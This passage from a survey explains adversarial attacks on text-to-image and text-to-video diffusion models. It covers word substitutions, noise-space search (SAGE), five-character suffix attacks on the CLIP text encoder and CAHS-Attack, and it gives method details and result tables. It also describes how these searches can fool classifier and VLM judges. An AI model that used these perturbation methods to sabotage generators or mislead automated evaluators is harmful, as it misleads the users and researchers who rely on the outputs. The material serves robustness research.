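### Why the object disappears

Du and colleagues examined the successful prompts and found three main patterns, which at least point to causes inside the generator.

The first concerns how quickly an object takes shape during denoising. One long prompt described a mountain with "steep slopes and a peak". When the attack replaced "peak" with "peafowl", the model drew a peafowl and no mountain. To check that the other words weren't responsible, Du and colleagues embedded "A photo of a mountain" and "A photo of a peafowl" separately and joined the two embeddings. The resulting picture also showed almost nothing of the mountain.

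Du and colleagues measured how fast an object forms using SSIM, a score for the structural similarity of two pictures. At each denoising step, they compared the unfinished picture with the final one. If the similarity rises from 0.30 to 0.45 in one step, the speed at that step is 0.15. According to them, the faster object determines the outline of the picture and the slower one never appears. They generated 1,000 images of various classes from the same starting noise and found that the speeds varied widely. Their explanation requires such differences, but the claim that the faster object prevents the slower one from appearing is based on a few pairs, like the mountain and the peafowl.

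Du and colleagues had better evidence for the second pattern, in which two objects with similar outlines merge. For "A photo of a silver salmon and a feather", the model drew a feather in the shape of a salmon. To reproduce this, they ran about eight of the 50 denoising steps with the salmon prompt, then continued from the unfinished picture with "a photo of a feather". The result closely resembled the picture from the combined prompt. When they switched to "a photo of a magician" instead, nothing like a magician appeared, because the early steps had fixed a coarse shape that suits a feather but not a person. They showed the same effect in both directions for several other pairs, such as a weasel and an elephant.

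The third pattern involves words with two senses. The prompt "a photo of a bat" produced pictures of the animal. When the attack added "and a ball", the animal disappeared, and a heat map of the model's cross-attention linked the word "bat" to a stick-like object. Du and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of the prompts "a bat", "a baseball bat" and "a bat and a ball", and embedded them with CLIP. The pictures for "a bat and a ball" spread across the regions of the other two groups.

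In a less obvious case, the prompt "a photo of a warthog and a traitor" produced images of something like a military vehicle or aircraft. "Warthog" is also the nickname of an American attack aircraft, and adding "traitor" seems to have made the model more likely to use that meaning.

The supplement adds a fourth pattern, that the effect of changing a word depends on its position in the prompt. In a description of clogs, replacing "footwear" near the beginning with "pistol" produced a picture of a pistol, but replacing "Dutch" near the end with "pistol" still produced clogs. For some other nouns the effect was reversed, so neither end of a prompt is consistently more vulnerable.

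### What the altered prompt asks for

A person who asks for "a photo of a bat and a ball" may well want sports equipment. In that case, a picture of a baseball bat would not be an error under the error-region definition. Du and colleagues count the picture as a failure of the model because they judge it by the original prompt.

They kept the noun fixed because changing "a photo of a salmon" to "a photo of a horse" and getting a horse would not show that the model had failed. If the altered prompt still names the salmon, a model that follows it should still draw one, however many other objects the prompt adds. Fixing the noun keeps the correct label the same, as the small budget does in attacks on images.

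The argument holds for prompts whose requested object is missing from the image, but a word can stay in a prompt while its meaning changes. The four prompts below all contain the original noun, and Du and colleagues present them all as successful attacks.

| Altered prompt | What the picture shows | Does the picture answer the altered prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a silver salmon and a feather" | A feather in the outline of a salmon | No, the salmon is missing |
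| The mountain description with "peafowl" for "peak" | A peafowl | No, the mountain is missing |
| "A photo of a bat and a ball" | A stick-like bat and no animal | Yes, in one sense of "bat" |
| "A photo of a warthog and a traitor" | A military vehicle or aircraft | No, the traitor is missing in either sense of "warthog" |

In the long prompts, the same problem comes from grammar. One attack changed "conch snails" to "conch sharks", and another changed a "sleeveless cloak" to a "cat cloak". The word "conch" remains, but a conch shark would be a kind of shark, so a picture of a shark would be a reasonable response. In a description of warthogs, the attack changed "a wild pig species" to "a wild rhino species" but left the name "warthogs" in a later sentence, so the prompt contradicts itself and no picture can match all of it.

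A single label is also a poor test for a prompt that asks for two objects. One adversarial prompt is "a photo of an ant and a buzzard". In a faithful picture, the buzzard would probably take up far more space than the ant, so the judge could easily label it a bird. The attack would then count as a success even though the model had made no mistake. Conversely, if the model draws only a zebra for "a zebra and a giraffe", the label is still "zebra" and the attack counts as a failure, even though the giraffe is missing. This second error resembles the invariance-based examples of Tramèr and colleagues.

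A better test would check whether the picture contains every object that x′ names. It would accept the ant and the buzzard, and catch the missing salmon and the missing giraffe. It still couldn't determine which kind of bat the user meant.

Du and colleagues don't report how many of their successes fall under each pattern, so the share that are real failures is unknown. The success rate of the random attack on short prompts suggests that adding almost anything to a five- or six-word prompt often changes the label. The 91.1% is therefore less surprising than it would be for an image classifier, where random noise of the same size as the attack usually doesn't change the label.

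### Replacing the label with a score for video

A video can go wrong in ways that a label doesn't register, such as showing the right object but leaving it motionless. Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *T2VAttack*, therefore replaced the label with a numerical score q for the video:

maximise q(G(x)) − q(G(x′)), subject to similarity(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here ε is a minimum similarity between the prompts, so a higher ε allows a smaller change to the prompt. The attack's result is now the size of the drop in the score, which has no natural point of success, so a researcher who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a threshold.

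Li and colleagues used two scores. The semantic score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the video and the clean prompt x, both computed with ViCLIP, a CLIP-like model for video. The motion score sums the optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. The most successful attack on motion would produce a completely still video.

The attacks are black-box. In the substitution attack, the program deletes each word in turn, generates a new video, and records how much the score falls. It then tries synonyms from a dictionary database for the words whose deletion lowered the score most, and replaces at most three words. This attack generates about 34 videos per prompt on average. In the insertion attack, the program tries 64 random words at the start of the prompt and keeps the most damaging one.

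Li and colleagues tested four video models on prompts that they had selected because the models handled them well. These are the average scores, on which lower values mean a more effective attack:

| Model | Semantic: clean | Semantic: substitution | Semantic: insertion | Motion: clean | Motion: substitution | Motion: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 81.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 45.2 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
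| CogVideoX | 79.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 | 83.6 | 29.3 | 20.7 |
| Open-Sora | 80.1 | 54.5 | 50.0 | 67.9 | 19.4 | 5.5 |
| HunyuanVideo | 83.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 72.1 | 36.6 | 42.2 |

Inserting one word almost stopped the motion in videos from ModelScope and Open-Sora. Insertion affected HunyuanVideo less, which Li and colleagues credit to a component that rewrites prompts before the model uses them. These results are for the worst word found, not a typical one. On ModelScope, the semantic score fell by 11.9 points when the program tried 8 words and by 25.1 when it tried 64. Trying more words also takes longer. A single video at HunyuanVideo's highest quality can take up to 50 minutes, so 64 videos could take more than two days.

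Changing a prompt can change what the video should show. Li and colleagues concede that replacing "two pandas" with "two women" may not produce a valid adversarial example, so they allowed only synonym substitutions. This restriction isn't always strict enough. One attack replaced "panda" with "ailurus", the scientific name for the genus of the red panda. A video of a red panda would match the new prompt, but the semantic score compares the video with the original prompt.

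Other examples are clearer failures. When the attack changed "a panda drinking coffee in a cafe in Paris" to "a panda drink coffee in a cafe in Paris", the panda disappeared from CogVideoX's video. The model also dropped the cyclist and the bicycle from a street scene when the attack put "diffuser" in front of the description. Both altered prompts still clearly describe what vanished, as the salmon prompt for Stable Diffusion did two years earlier.

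An attack can lower the motion score without stopping the motion that the prompt described. On CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, some attacks did this by making the moving objects smaller or the background steadier. The score fell because fewer parts of the picture moved, but a viewer might see nothing wrong with the video.

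## Searching the noise as well as the prompt

Unlike a change to the prompt, a change to the noise can't alter what the picture should show. If the prompt is "A photo of a cat", the right picture contains a cat whatever random numbers the model starts from. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact in an attack called SAGE, which can shift the noise, add a vector after the prompt, or add ordinary words to the prompt.

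### A ball around the noise

The noise z is a list of numbers, like an image. An attacker can change any of them by 0.01 and measure the total change with a norm, so the search doesn't need the relaxation that Du and colleagues used to make words differentiable. For a fixed prompt x and a shift d, the problem is:

maximise loss(G(x, z + d)), subject to ‖d‖∞ ≤ 1

The loss is minus the judge's score for the object that the prompt names. SAGE starts from d = 0 and repeats this step up to 500 times:

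d ← clip(d + r · α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to d))

The clip keeps every number in d between −1 and 1. The step size α is 0.05, and r is a random number between 0 and 1 that helps the search escape poor local solutions. Apart from r, this is projected gradient descent.

A budget of 1 is large here, because the numbers in z have a standard deviation of 1. About 68% of them lie between −1 and 1, and the attacker could set all of those to zero without exceeding the budget. Such noise would almost never occur in ordinary use, so a failure on it would mean little.

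Liu and colleagues therefore also checked whether z + d still looked like a normal random draw. They used limits on the mean and variance, along with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which compares a set of values with a normal distribution. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 12.7% of the successful shifts failed this check, compared with 75.0% when they used ordinary projected gradient descent.

In an attack on a photograph, a small budget keeps the correct label from changing. No change to the noise, however large, can alter the correct label, so the constraint there serves to keep z + d plausible as random noise. The Shapiro–Wilk test checks this only in part, because it ignores where each value sits in the grid. Sorting the grid from smallest to largest would not change the test result, although a random generator would almost never produce a sorted grid.

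### The added vector

The second search leaves z alone and appends one vector e to the embedded prompt, as if the prompt had an extra word. The update has the same form:

e ← clip(e + r · α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to e))

Here the clip keeps each number in e between −2.5 and 2.5, and α is 0.001. Since e starts at zero and the search takes at most 250 steps, no number can move further than 0.25, so the clip never has any effect.

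No word has the embedding e, so nobody can type it. To find prompts that people could type, SAGE uses the language model LLaMA to generate at least 100 plausible next words. SAGE then searches for a harmful vector near one of them, extends the prompt with the word closest to that vector, and repeats this for up to ten words.

### Gradients through many denoising steps

To compute the gradient for d, the program has to work back from the picture through every denoising step to the starting noise. The gradient can shrink at each step. If each step kept 90% of it, only about 0.003% would remain after 100 steps. The update uses only the gradient's sign, but rounding errors can flip the sign of a number that small. The calculation also needs so much memory that Liu and colleagues had to use 16-bit numbers to fit it on an 80 GB graphics processor for their comparison with ordinary projected gradient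 descent.

SAGE gives the gradient a shorter route. During the search, it mixes a little of the shift into the partly denoised grid, 20 steps from the end by default:

new grid = 0.9 × grid + 0.1 × d

The program then works back through only the last 20 steps. After the search, it removes this shortcut and generates the final picture from z + d in the usual way.

The gradient is approximate, because it measures the effect of adding d late in the process, while the finished attack adds it at the start. To check that the shortcut itself wasn't causing the failures, Liu and colleagues compared 256,000 pairs of pictures made with and without it. The judge's top label differed in only 0.02% of pairs. The success rate depends somewhat on where the shortcut joins the process. With 40 steps to work back through, 86% of searches succeeded according to the judge, compared with 100% for 30 steps or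 fewer.

The added vector doesn't have this problem, because the prompt's embedding enters at every denoising step, so the gradient can reach it directly from the last few steps.

### Success rates and kinds of failure

Liu and colleagues tested three text-to-image diffusion models and StyleGAN-XL, an image generator of a different design. They used 20 common objects and repeated each experiment 512 times. Three students from a group of seven rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt, and an average rating below 3 counted as a failure.

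| Model | Noise: success by judge | Noise: success by people | Noise: failed plausibility check | Vector: success by people | Words: success by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% | 87.5% | 59.8% |
| DeepFloyd | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% | 84.2% | 52.1% |
| GLIDE | 100% | 88.9% | 8.6% | 88.0% | 70.7% |
| StyleGAN-XL | 100% | 85.0% | 7.4% | – | – |

The columns use different standards for success. A shift of the noise has to spoil one picture. A vector has to spoil more than 80 of 100 pictures made from fresh noise, and a set of added words has to spoil more than 10. Most successful prompts spoiled far more than that minimum, and on Stable Diffusion 2.1 people rejected an average of 67.5% of their pictures.

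Some pictures made from shifted noise were distorted beyond recognition, and others looked natural but showed a suitable background with no cat. Liu and colleagues found that the distorted pictures come from connected regions of noise, and argued that random sampling must therefore have some chance of reaching them, but that chance could be negligible. Even a box that covered the middle 99% of the distribution for each of 10,000 noise values would contain only about 2 in 10⁴⁴ random draws. They also saw distorted pictures from ordinary random noise, which is better evidence that sampling reaches these regions, but they didn't report how often this happened.

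The object can be missing even without an attack. For five objects that SAGE had identified as fragile, including umbrellas and unicycles, random noise produced a picture without the object 2.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% on version 1.5 and 50.5% on GLIDE. A search on GLIDE for one of these objects would therefore often start from a picture that already lacked it.

The added words exposed problems with actions and grammar. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually drew "A photo of a cat and fish" correctly, but when "fighting" replaced "and", 97% of the pictures had no cat. The model seems to have treated "fighting fish" as the name of a fish. It also turned "a cat drawing a flower" into a drawing of a cat and a flower. On prompts with this kind of noun-verb confusion, people rejected 90.4% of its pictures and 26.5% of DeepFloyd's. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepFloyd's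 use of a large language model as its text encoder.

The added vectors could change the object in the image to a different one. One made "A photo of a cat" produce a car every time, although the altered text was still closer in CLIP similarity to the cat prompt (0.742) than to "A photo of a car" (0.546). This is less clearly an error than the failures found by searching the noise. The denoising network may simply treat the vector as "car", in which case it is following part of its input and ignoring the rest.

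Later work on newer models supports the premise that the noise alone can determine whether a picture is correct. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) generated pictures for 398 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and counted a picture as correct if two automatic judges passed it. A single picture was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, but when 16 pictures were generated per prompt, at least one was correct for 75.6%. Researchers also search the noise to improve pictures, which is the same problem with the sign of the loss reversed.

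### A bad picture or a fooled judge

Any attack of this kind faces a difficulty because the gradient reaches the noise through the classifier that judges the image. The search can lower the score for "cat" by removing the cat, or by leaving a recognizable cat in place and adjusting the pixels so that the classifier mislabels it, as in the attacks that Szegedy and colleagues introduced. The loss is the same either way, and the second route may need a smaller change.

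When Liu and colleagues ran ordinary projected gradient descent on the noise of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the judge counted 64.3% of the searches as successes, but people confirmed only 12.5%, so the judge was wrong about most of the generator's apparent failures.

SAGE makes the judge harder to fool by adding up the scores of several models, including a standard image classifier, an object detector and a classifier trained to withstand altered images. A shift that exploits a weakness in one of them leaves the others' scores high. But the models all relied too much on texture and could still be fooled, so Liu and colleagues trained another classifier on pictures reduced to their outlines. A faint pattern on a cat's fur barely affects the cat's outline. In a test of 40 searches, adding this classifier raised the share of real failures from 32.5% to 77.5%.

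In the main experiment the figure was 80.7%, so about one in five successes still came from fooling the judge. On DeepFloyd it was one in four. Adding more classifiers can reduce the problem but can't rule it out, because the search attacks all of them at once.

The judge also misses failures, because it checks only whether the object is present. For "A photo of a cat drawing a flower", it found a failure in 6% of the pictures, while people found one in 95%. This probably explains why people confirmed more successes (59.8%) than the judge counted (55.3%) in the search for words on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

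### Newer judges

Many recent evaluations use a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that can also answer questions about images. On ordinary generated pictures, VLMs agree fairly well with people. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests pictures made from several reference images, three VLMs each matched the majority of five people on about 85% of yes-or-no checks. The best Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.642. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found a VLM good at judging whether a picture fits its prompt but too lenient about visible defects, so the VLM might well pass some of the distorted pictures that SAGE finds.

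Agreement on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of agreement on pictures that a search has selected. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 1% of good pictures. A search that tried 500 good pictures at random would find at least one such mistake 99% of the time, and a search that uses gradients looks for these mistakes directly.

Bhatnagar measured a mild version of this effect. One VLM chose the best of 16 pictures for each prompt, and a different VLM judged the choice. For comparison, the judge also assessed a single random picture from a version of the generator trained further with reinforcement learning (RL). Of the pictures that people considered wrong, the judge passed 34.7% of the chosen ones and 18.8% of the random ones. Bhatnagar's explanation is that a wrong picture that beats 15 others tends to be wrong in a way that VLMs overlook. The two groups came from different versions of the generator,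 which could account for part of the gap, but two other VLM judges made the same kind of mistake.

A judge based on an object detector erred in the other direction. It passed 78.9% of the correct chosen pictures and 89.7% of the correct ones from the RL version, which had been trained to satisfy a similar detector. The RL version led by 5.5 percentage points when people judged the pictures and by 10.8 points with the detector, but trailed by half a point with the VLM judge. Counting successes with a different model from the one used in the search is therefore not enough if both models make the same mistakes. Bhatnagar recommends using a different kind of judge or checking the selected pictures by hand.

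### Taking the label from the generator

Another option is to do without an outside judge and ask the generator which caption fits the picture. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, showed how to do this without any further training. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a caption c given an image is:

P(c | image) = P(c) × P(image | c) / (the sum of the same product over all captions)

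If all the captions are equally likely beforehand, the P(c) terms cancel. As in AdvDM, the denoising loss stands in for the negative logarithm of P(image | c). Li and colleagues therefore add fresh noise u to the image, ask the network to predict u with each caption in turn, and measure the error:

error(c) = average over u and τ of ‖u − prediction(noisy image, τ, c)‖²

P(c | image) ≈ exp(−error(c)) / (the sum of exp(−error) over all captions)

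As before, τ is the denoising step. If the errors in predicting the noise are 10.0 for "cat", 10.5 for "dog" and 12.0 for "fox", the probabilities are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and the label is "cat" because that caption gives the lowest error.

The error varies much more between draws of u than between captions, so Li and colleagues use the same draws for every caption. Suppose the correct caption, "cat", has errors of 8.0 and 12.0 on two draws, and "dog" has errors of 8.5 and 12.5. The error for "cat" is 0.5 lower on each draw, but comparing "dog" on the first draw with "cat" on the second would give the wrong label.

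With Stable Diffusion 2.0, this classifier correctly labelled 61.4% of a sample of ImageNet photographs, compared with 58.2% for a small CLIP model and 76.8% for a much larger one. It scored 38.5% on Winoground, which tests whether a model can match two captions with the same words in a different order to the right pictures. The larger CLIP model scored 33.0%, guessing scores 25%, and people scored 89.5%.

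When the target is a generator, the method avoids the mismatch between two models trained differently. If G draws a picture for "cat" and its own noise predictions favour "dog", G is inconsistent. But as with CLIP, a distorted picture that fits none of the listed captions still gets a label. The noise predictions have gradients too, so an attacker could try to fool the method like any other classifier. The method is also slow. Labelling one image took 18 seconds for a pet photograph and about 1,000 seconds with the 1,000 ImageNet labels. At 18 seconds per step, judging one 500-step SAGE search would take two and a half hours.

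A generator might also score its own mistakes as correct. If it treats "a cat drawing a flower" as a drawing of a cat and a flower, it should predict the noise in such a drawing well when given that caption. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*. They generated pictures with three versions of Stable Diffusion, had three people check them, and used each version to pick the original prompt from a list. Each version picked the original prompt more often for the pictures that people had approved than for the full set, so its choice didn't depend only on which prompt had produced the picture.

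There is little evidence about the kinds of pictures that generators draw worst. Only 6 of the 400 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew for prompts about position passed the human check, so its accuracy at classifying correct pictures of that kind rests on six examples. Across the tasks, versions that drew more accurately also classified their own pictures more accurately, which suggests that generators are poor at classifying things they can't draw. Generators also have difficulty classifying each other's pictures. When Stable Diffusion 3 Medium classified pictures from the two older versions instead of its own, its accuracy fell by up to 38 percentage points on prompts with two objects.

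## Moving the prompt's embedding without generating an image

Du and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both had to generate pictures to find out whether a change to the input had worked. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, took the picture out of the search. Their attack adds a word of five characters to the prompt and chooses the characters by looking only at the output of the text encoder. With T(x) for the embedding of the prompt x, the problem is:

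minimise cos(T(x), T(x′)), where x′ is x followed by a five-character word

Here cos is the cosine similarity. The problem involves no label, judge or generator, so the search takes little compute. The program runs the text encoder once to score a candidate, whereas generating an image in 50 denoising steps with classifier-free guidance would also require 100 runs of the denoising network. The similarity doesn't depend on the noise z either, so the search doesn't need to average over random draws. Zhuang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack that needed 10,000 queries to the generator for each altered prompt.

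The attacker needs access to the text encoder, which Stable Diffusion takes from CLIP, but not to the rest of the model. The usual terms don't describe this partial access well. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call the attack white-box, while a later paper that assumes the same access calls its own version black-box.

The search assumes that moving the embedding far enough will change the content of the picture. The prompt reaches the denoising network only through its embedding, so with z fixed, an unchanged embedding gives an unchanged picture. But a different embedding doesn't guarantee different content, because the network may draw the same bicycle for many embeddings. *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) minimises the same similarity but generates a picture after each change to the suffix, and stops only when the picture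 shows something else.

### Three ways to choose five characters

With the 95 printable characters of an English keyboard, there are about 7.7 billion five-character suffixes. Zhuang and colleagues tried three ways of searching:

- The gradient search treats the suffix as a choice among candidate tokens and applies projected gradient descent to that choice for 100 steps.
- The greedy search scores candidate characters and keeps the five that lower the similarity most.
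- The genetic search keeps a population of suffixes, changes them at random and favours those with the lowest similarity. It ran for 50 rounds with 20 candidates each, or about 1,000 suffixes.

They tested the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 prompts written by ChatGPT and ten pictures per prompt. The untargeted column gives the average CLIP similarity between the picture and the clean prompt. The targeted column is for a version of the attack that tries to remove one object, and it gives the similarity between the picture and a caption naming that object.

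| Suffix | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Random | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| Gradient | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Random characters have little effect here, whereas random changes of wording spoiled four out of five short prompts in Du and colleagues' tests. In this respect the attack is closer to the original attacks on image classifiers. Because the search generates no images, it can't succeed by fooling a model that judges them, as some of Liu and colleagues' searches did.

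In one example, a suffix beginning with "E$9" lowered the score for "A black bicycle against a brick wall" from 0.293 to 0.217, and the model drew robots. The genetic search lowered the score by about the same amount on average, but the average doesn't show how many of the 200 pictures were wrong.

### Removing one object

In the targeted version, the attacker chooses what should disappear, such as the young man from "A snake and a young man". Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten sentences that end with "and a young man". For each sentence, they subtracted the embedding without the ending from the embedding with it, then looked for dimensions in which the differences had the same sign across sentences. They call this a majority vote, but at their threshold of 0.9 all ten signs have to agree. If the signs were random, about one dimension in 512 would pass.

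The search then minimises the cosine similarity over only the selected dimensions. Suppose an embedding has four numbers, T(x) = (3, 1, 2, 2), and the first two are selected. The first suffix gives (1, 3, 2, 2) and the second gives (3, 1, −2, 2). Over all four numbers, their similarities to T(x) are 0.78 and 0.56, so the untargeted attack uses the second suffix. Over the first two numbers, the similarities are 0.60 and 1, so the targeted attack uses the first.

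The objective places no constraint on the other dimensions, so the suffix may change the snake as well. Zhuang and colleagues show examples in which the rest of the scene remains, such as one where a plate disappears but the apple stays, but their scores measure only the removal.

### What a meaningless word should do to the picture

Closeness is now measured by a count of characters. A reader would still take "A snake and a young man C63RR" as a request for a snake and a young man, and would expect the same picture, except perhaps for some lettering. The correct answer is therefore more certain than for "a bat and a ball", where the added words are real words and can change the meaning of "bat".

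Zhuang and colleagues wondered whether the meaningless suffix produced robots by placing an "E" after "wall", since *WALL-E* is a film about a robot. Adding only "E" or "WALLE" left the bicycle in place, with scores of 0.297 and 0.291. Changing "wall" to "wall-E" occasionally produced a robot, but the average score was still 0.285, so the accidental reference to the film can explain at most a small part of the effect.

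The suffix is visible, unlike a small change to a photograph. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that a nonsense word is easy to detect.

An attack that edits the prompt's own words can change the prompt's meaning, as when "a red ball" becomes "a red bell". In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) minimised the same similarity by inserting, deleting or replacing up to k characters anywhere in the prompt. With k = 2 and no other limit, the search turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop", and the model generated images that matched the new captions. The researchers therefore adopted a rule from earlier work that no edit may create a new English word. The rule relies on a dictionary, so the search could still produce words missing from it, such as "smurf".

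Edits that obey the rule can still change the subject of the image. Changing two characters in a caption about a grizzly bear made Stable Diffusion 1.5 generate a footballer, and changing two in a caption about a woman on skis made it generate a lizard.

### Edits inside the prompt

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) allows both kinds of change. A genetic search first alters three characters inside the prompt, as in "bic)cle". In each round it either changes an altered character again, or restores it and alters another. A tree search then adds three characters at the end, one at a time. It scores each choice by the best of several random completions of the suffix. Both stages minimise the cosine similarity between T(x) and T(x′).

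Xia and colleagues used Du and colleagues' short and long ImageNet prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 50 pictures for each of the 1,000 classes. A stronger attack should raise FID and lower the other two measures.

| Attack | Short: FID | Short: text similarity | Short: CLIP score | Long: FID | Long: text similarity | Long: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 1.000 | 0.279 | 18.0 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
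| Five-character suffix, greedy | 23.9 | 0.721 | 0.276 | 15.8 | 0.818 | 0.313 |
| Five-character suffix, genetic | 31.3 | 0.600 | 0.257 | 16.6 | 0.797 | 0.318 |
| Projected gradient descent | 29.7 | 0.653 | 0.263 | 15.9 | 0.806 | 0.325 |
| Du and colleagues | 30.1 | 0.522 | 0.269 | 16.3 | 0.781 | 0.331 |
| CAHS-Attack | 118.9 | 0.185 | 0.149 | 79.3 | 0.328 | 0.253 |

CAHS-Attack is far ahead on every measure, but it also has a different budget. A further test by Xia and colleagues separates the two kinds of edit:

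| Edits | Short: FID | Short: CLIP score | Long: FID | Long: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-character suffix only | 26.7 | 0.259 | 16.0 | 0.323 |
| Three characters inside only | 65.6 | 0.163 | 29.9 | 0.256 |
| Three inside, plus a fixed suffix such as "###" | 110.8 | 0.160 | 74.4 | 0.257 |
| Both searches (CAHS-Attack) | 118.9 | 0.149 | 79.3 | 0.253 |

On short prompts, the suffix alone does about as well as the genetic search of Zhuang and colleagues. Nearly all the drop in CLIP score comes from the edits inside the prompt, which can damage the name of the object. In "A photo of a hen", three edits can replace every letter of "hen". A reader could then no longer tell what the prompt asked for, so a picture without a hen would not be an error.

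### Which measure records a wrong picture

Text similarity compares T(x) with T(x′) and does not involve an image. The search minimises this similarity, so a low value shows only that the search worked. Other researchers use the same measure to decide whether an altered prompt is still close to x, and a prompt with a value of 0.185 might well fail that test.

FID is calculated from the generated pictures, but it compares the whole collection with real photographs, regardless of which prompt produced which picture. If every hen prompt produced a goose and every goose prompt produced a hen, FID would stay the same. It can also rise when the pictures show the right objects in an odd style. On long prompts, adding a fixed suffix such as "###" to the edited prompts more than doubled FID but barely changed the CLIP score.

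Only the CLIP score compares a picture with a text. *EMoE* (2025) makes the same distinction and warns that CLIP has known biases. The score is also noisy for single pictures. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that changing an image by one pixel value changed the score by 0.74 on average and by up to 7.30. If those figures are on the usual scale of 0 to 100, the average change is about the same as the effect of a random suffix in the tests by Zhuang and colleagues.

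A low CLIP score shows that a picture is wrong only if the picture is compared with the clean prompt. Zhuang and colleagues say they used the clean prompt, but Xia and colleagues don't specify. If Xia and colleagues used the altered prompt, part of the drop to 0.149 could come from its garbled text. Using the altered prompt would also explain why Du and colleagues' attack appears to do nothing to long prompts, although it usually changed the label in their own tests. That attack adds real words, so a picture that followed them would match the altered prompt well.

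The results on long prompts also count against the assumption that moving the prompt's embedding changes the image. All four earlier attacks lowered the text similarity to about 0.8, yet FID fell slightly and the CLIP score hardly changed. A moderate shift in the embedding seems to have little effect on the image.

### Whether the weakness belongs to CLIP

Zhuang et al. and Xia et al. both blame CLIP's text encoder, but they tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they couldn't compare its encoder with another. Abad Rocamora et al. made that comparison by replacing only the encoder. They used a CLIP encoder that they had trained further on altered captions to keep T(x′) close to the original T(x). They then ran a new attack on each version, using MS-COCO captions, and scored the images against the clean captions with a different CLIP model. All scores are multiplied by 100.

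| Characters changed | SD 1.5: similarity | SD 1.5: CLIP score | SD 1.5, hardened: similarity | SD 1.5, hardened: CLIP score | SDXL: CLIP score | SDXL, hardened: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 31.5 | – | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 55.9 | 27.5 | 86.6 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 33.2 | 23.0 | 73.2 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 60.0 | 22.6 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 17.4 | 49.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

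Within each column, lower similarity goes with worse images, which supports using similarity as a substitute for image quality. For two-character perturbations, the hardened encoder reduces the loss of CLIP score by about a third in both models. The encoder is therefore part of the problem, but probably not all of it. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) also found causes in the denoising network.

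Similarities can't be compared between encoders, however. The hardened encoder at three characters has a higher similarity than the original at one character (60.0 against 55.9) but a lower CLIP score (22.6 against 27.5). Hardening may pull all embeddings closer together, so that a smaller shift means a larger change in content. Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw the embeddings of ten class names move closer together in this way when they trained without the rule against new words.

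A larger CLIP encoder helps only a little. SDXL combines the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a much bigger one, but two characters still lower its score by 7.3 points, compared with 8.5 for the earlier model.

Newer generators rely less on CLIP. According to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5, a language model, to two CLIP encoders, and FLUX.1 encodes the prompt with T5 and takes only one summary vector from CLIP. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of this attack on a generator whose main text encoder is T5 or another language model. The five models that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 all use CLIP-type encoders.

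The indirect evidence is mixed. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025), which studies how to recover content a model was trained to forget, reports that attacks built for Stable Diffusion often fail on FLUX. In FLUX, T5's output is nearly 18 times larger than CLIP's, and optimising one prompt can take over 20 minutes. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) found that prompts about nudity lie much further apart in T5's embedding space than in CLIP's. If the same is true of other subjects, a search could move a T5 embedding a long way without changing what the picture shows.

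In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), ordinary changes of wording and spelling lowered the average CLIP score of FLUX-1.1-Pro only from 32.05 to 32.00. Those changes weren't chosen by a search, and random suffixes also had little effect on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Brittlebench* (2026) did find that typing errors and altered spacing lowered the accuracy of even the largest language models it tested by several points, but on text tasks rather than image generation.

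## Comparing distributions of images instead of labels

Suppose a text-to-image model leaves out the ball in one of every ten pictures it generates for "a red ball on green grass". An attacker alters the prompt in a way that doesn't change how often the ball appears, then generates one picture from each version. In 9% of trials, the clean prompt gives a ball and the altered one doesn't. An attacker who tries 50 such alterations should expect four or five apparent successes. Real models can be much less reliable. For five fragile objects, Liu and colleagues found the object missing from about half of GLIDE's ordinary pictures.

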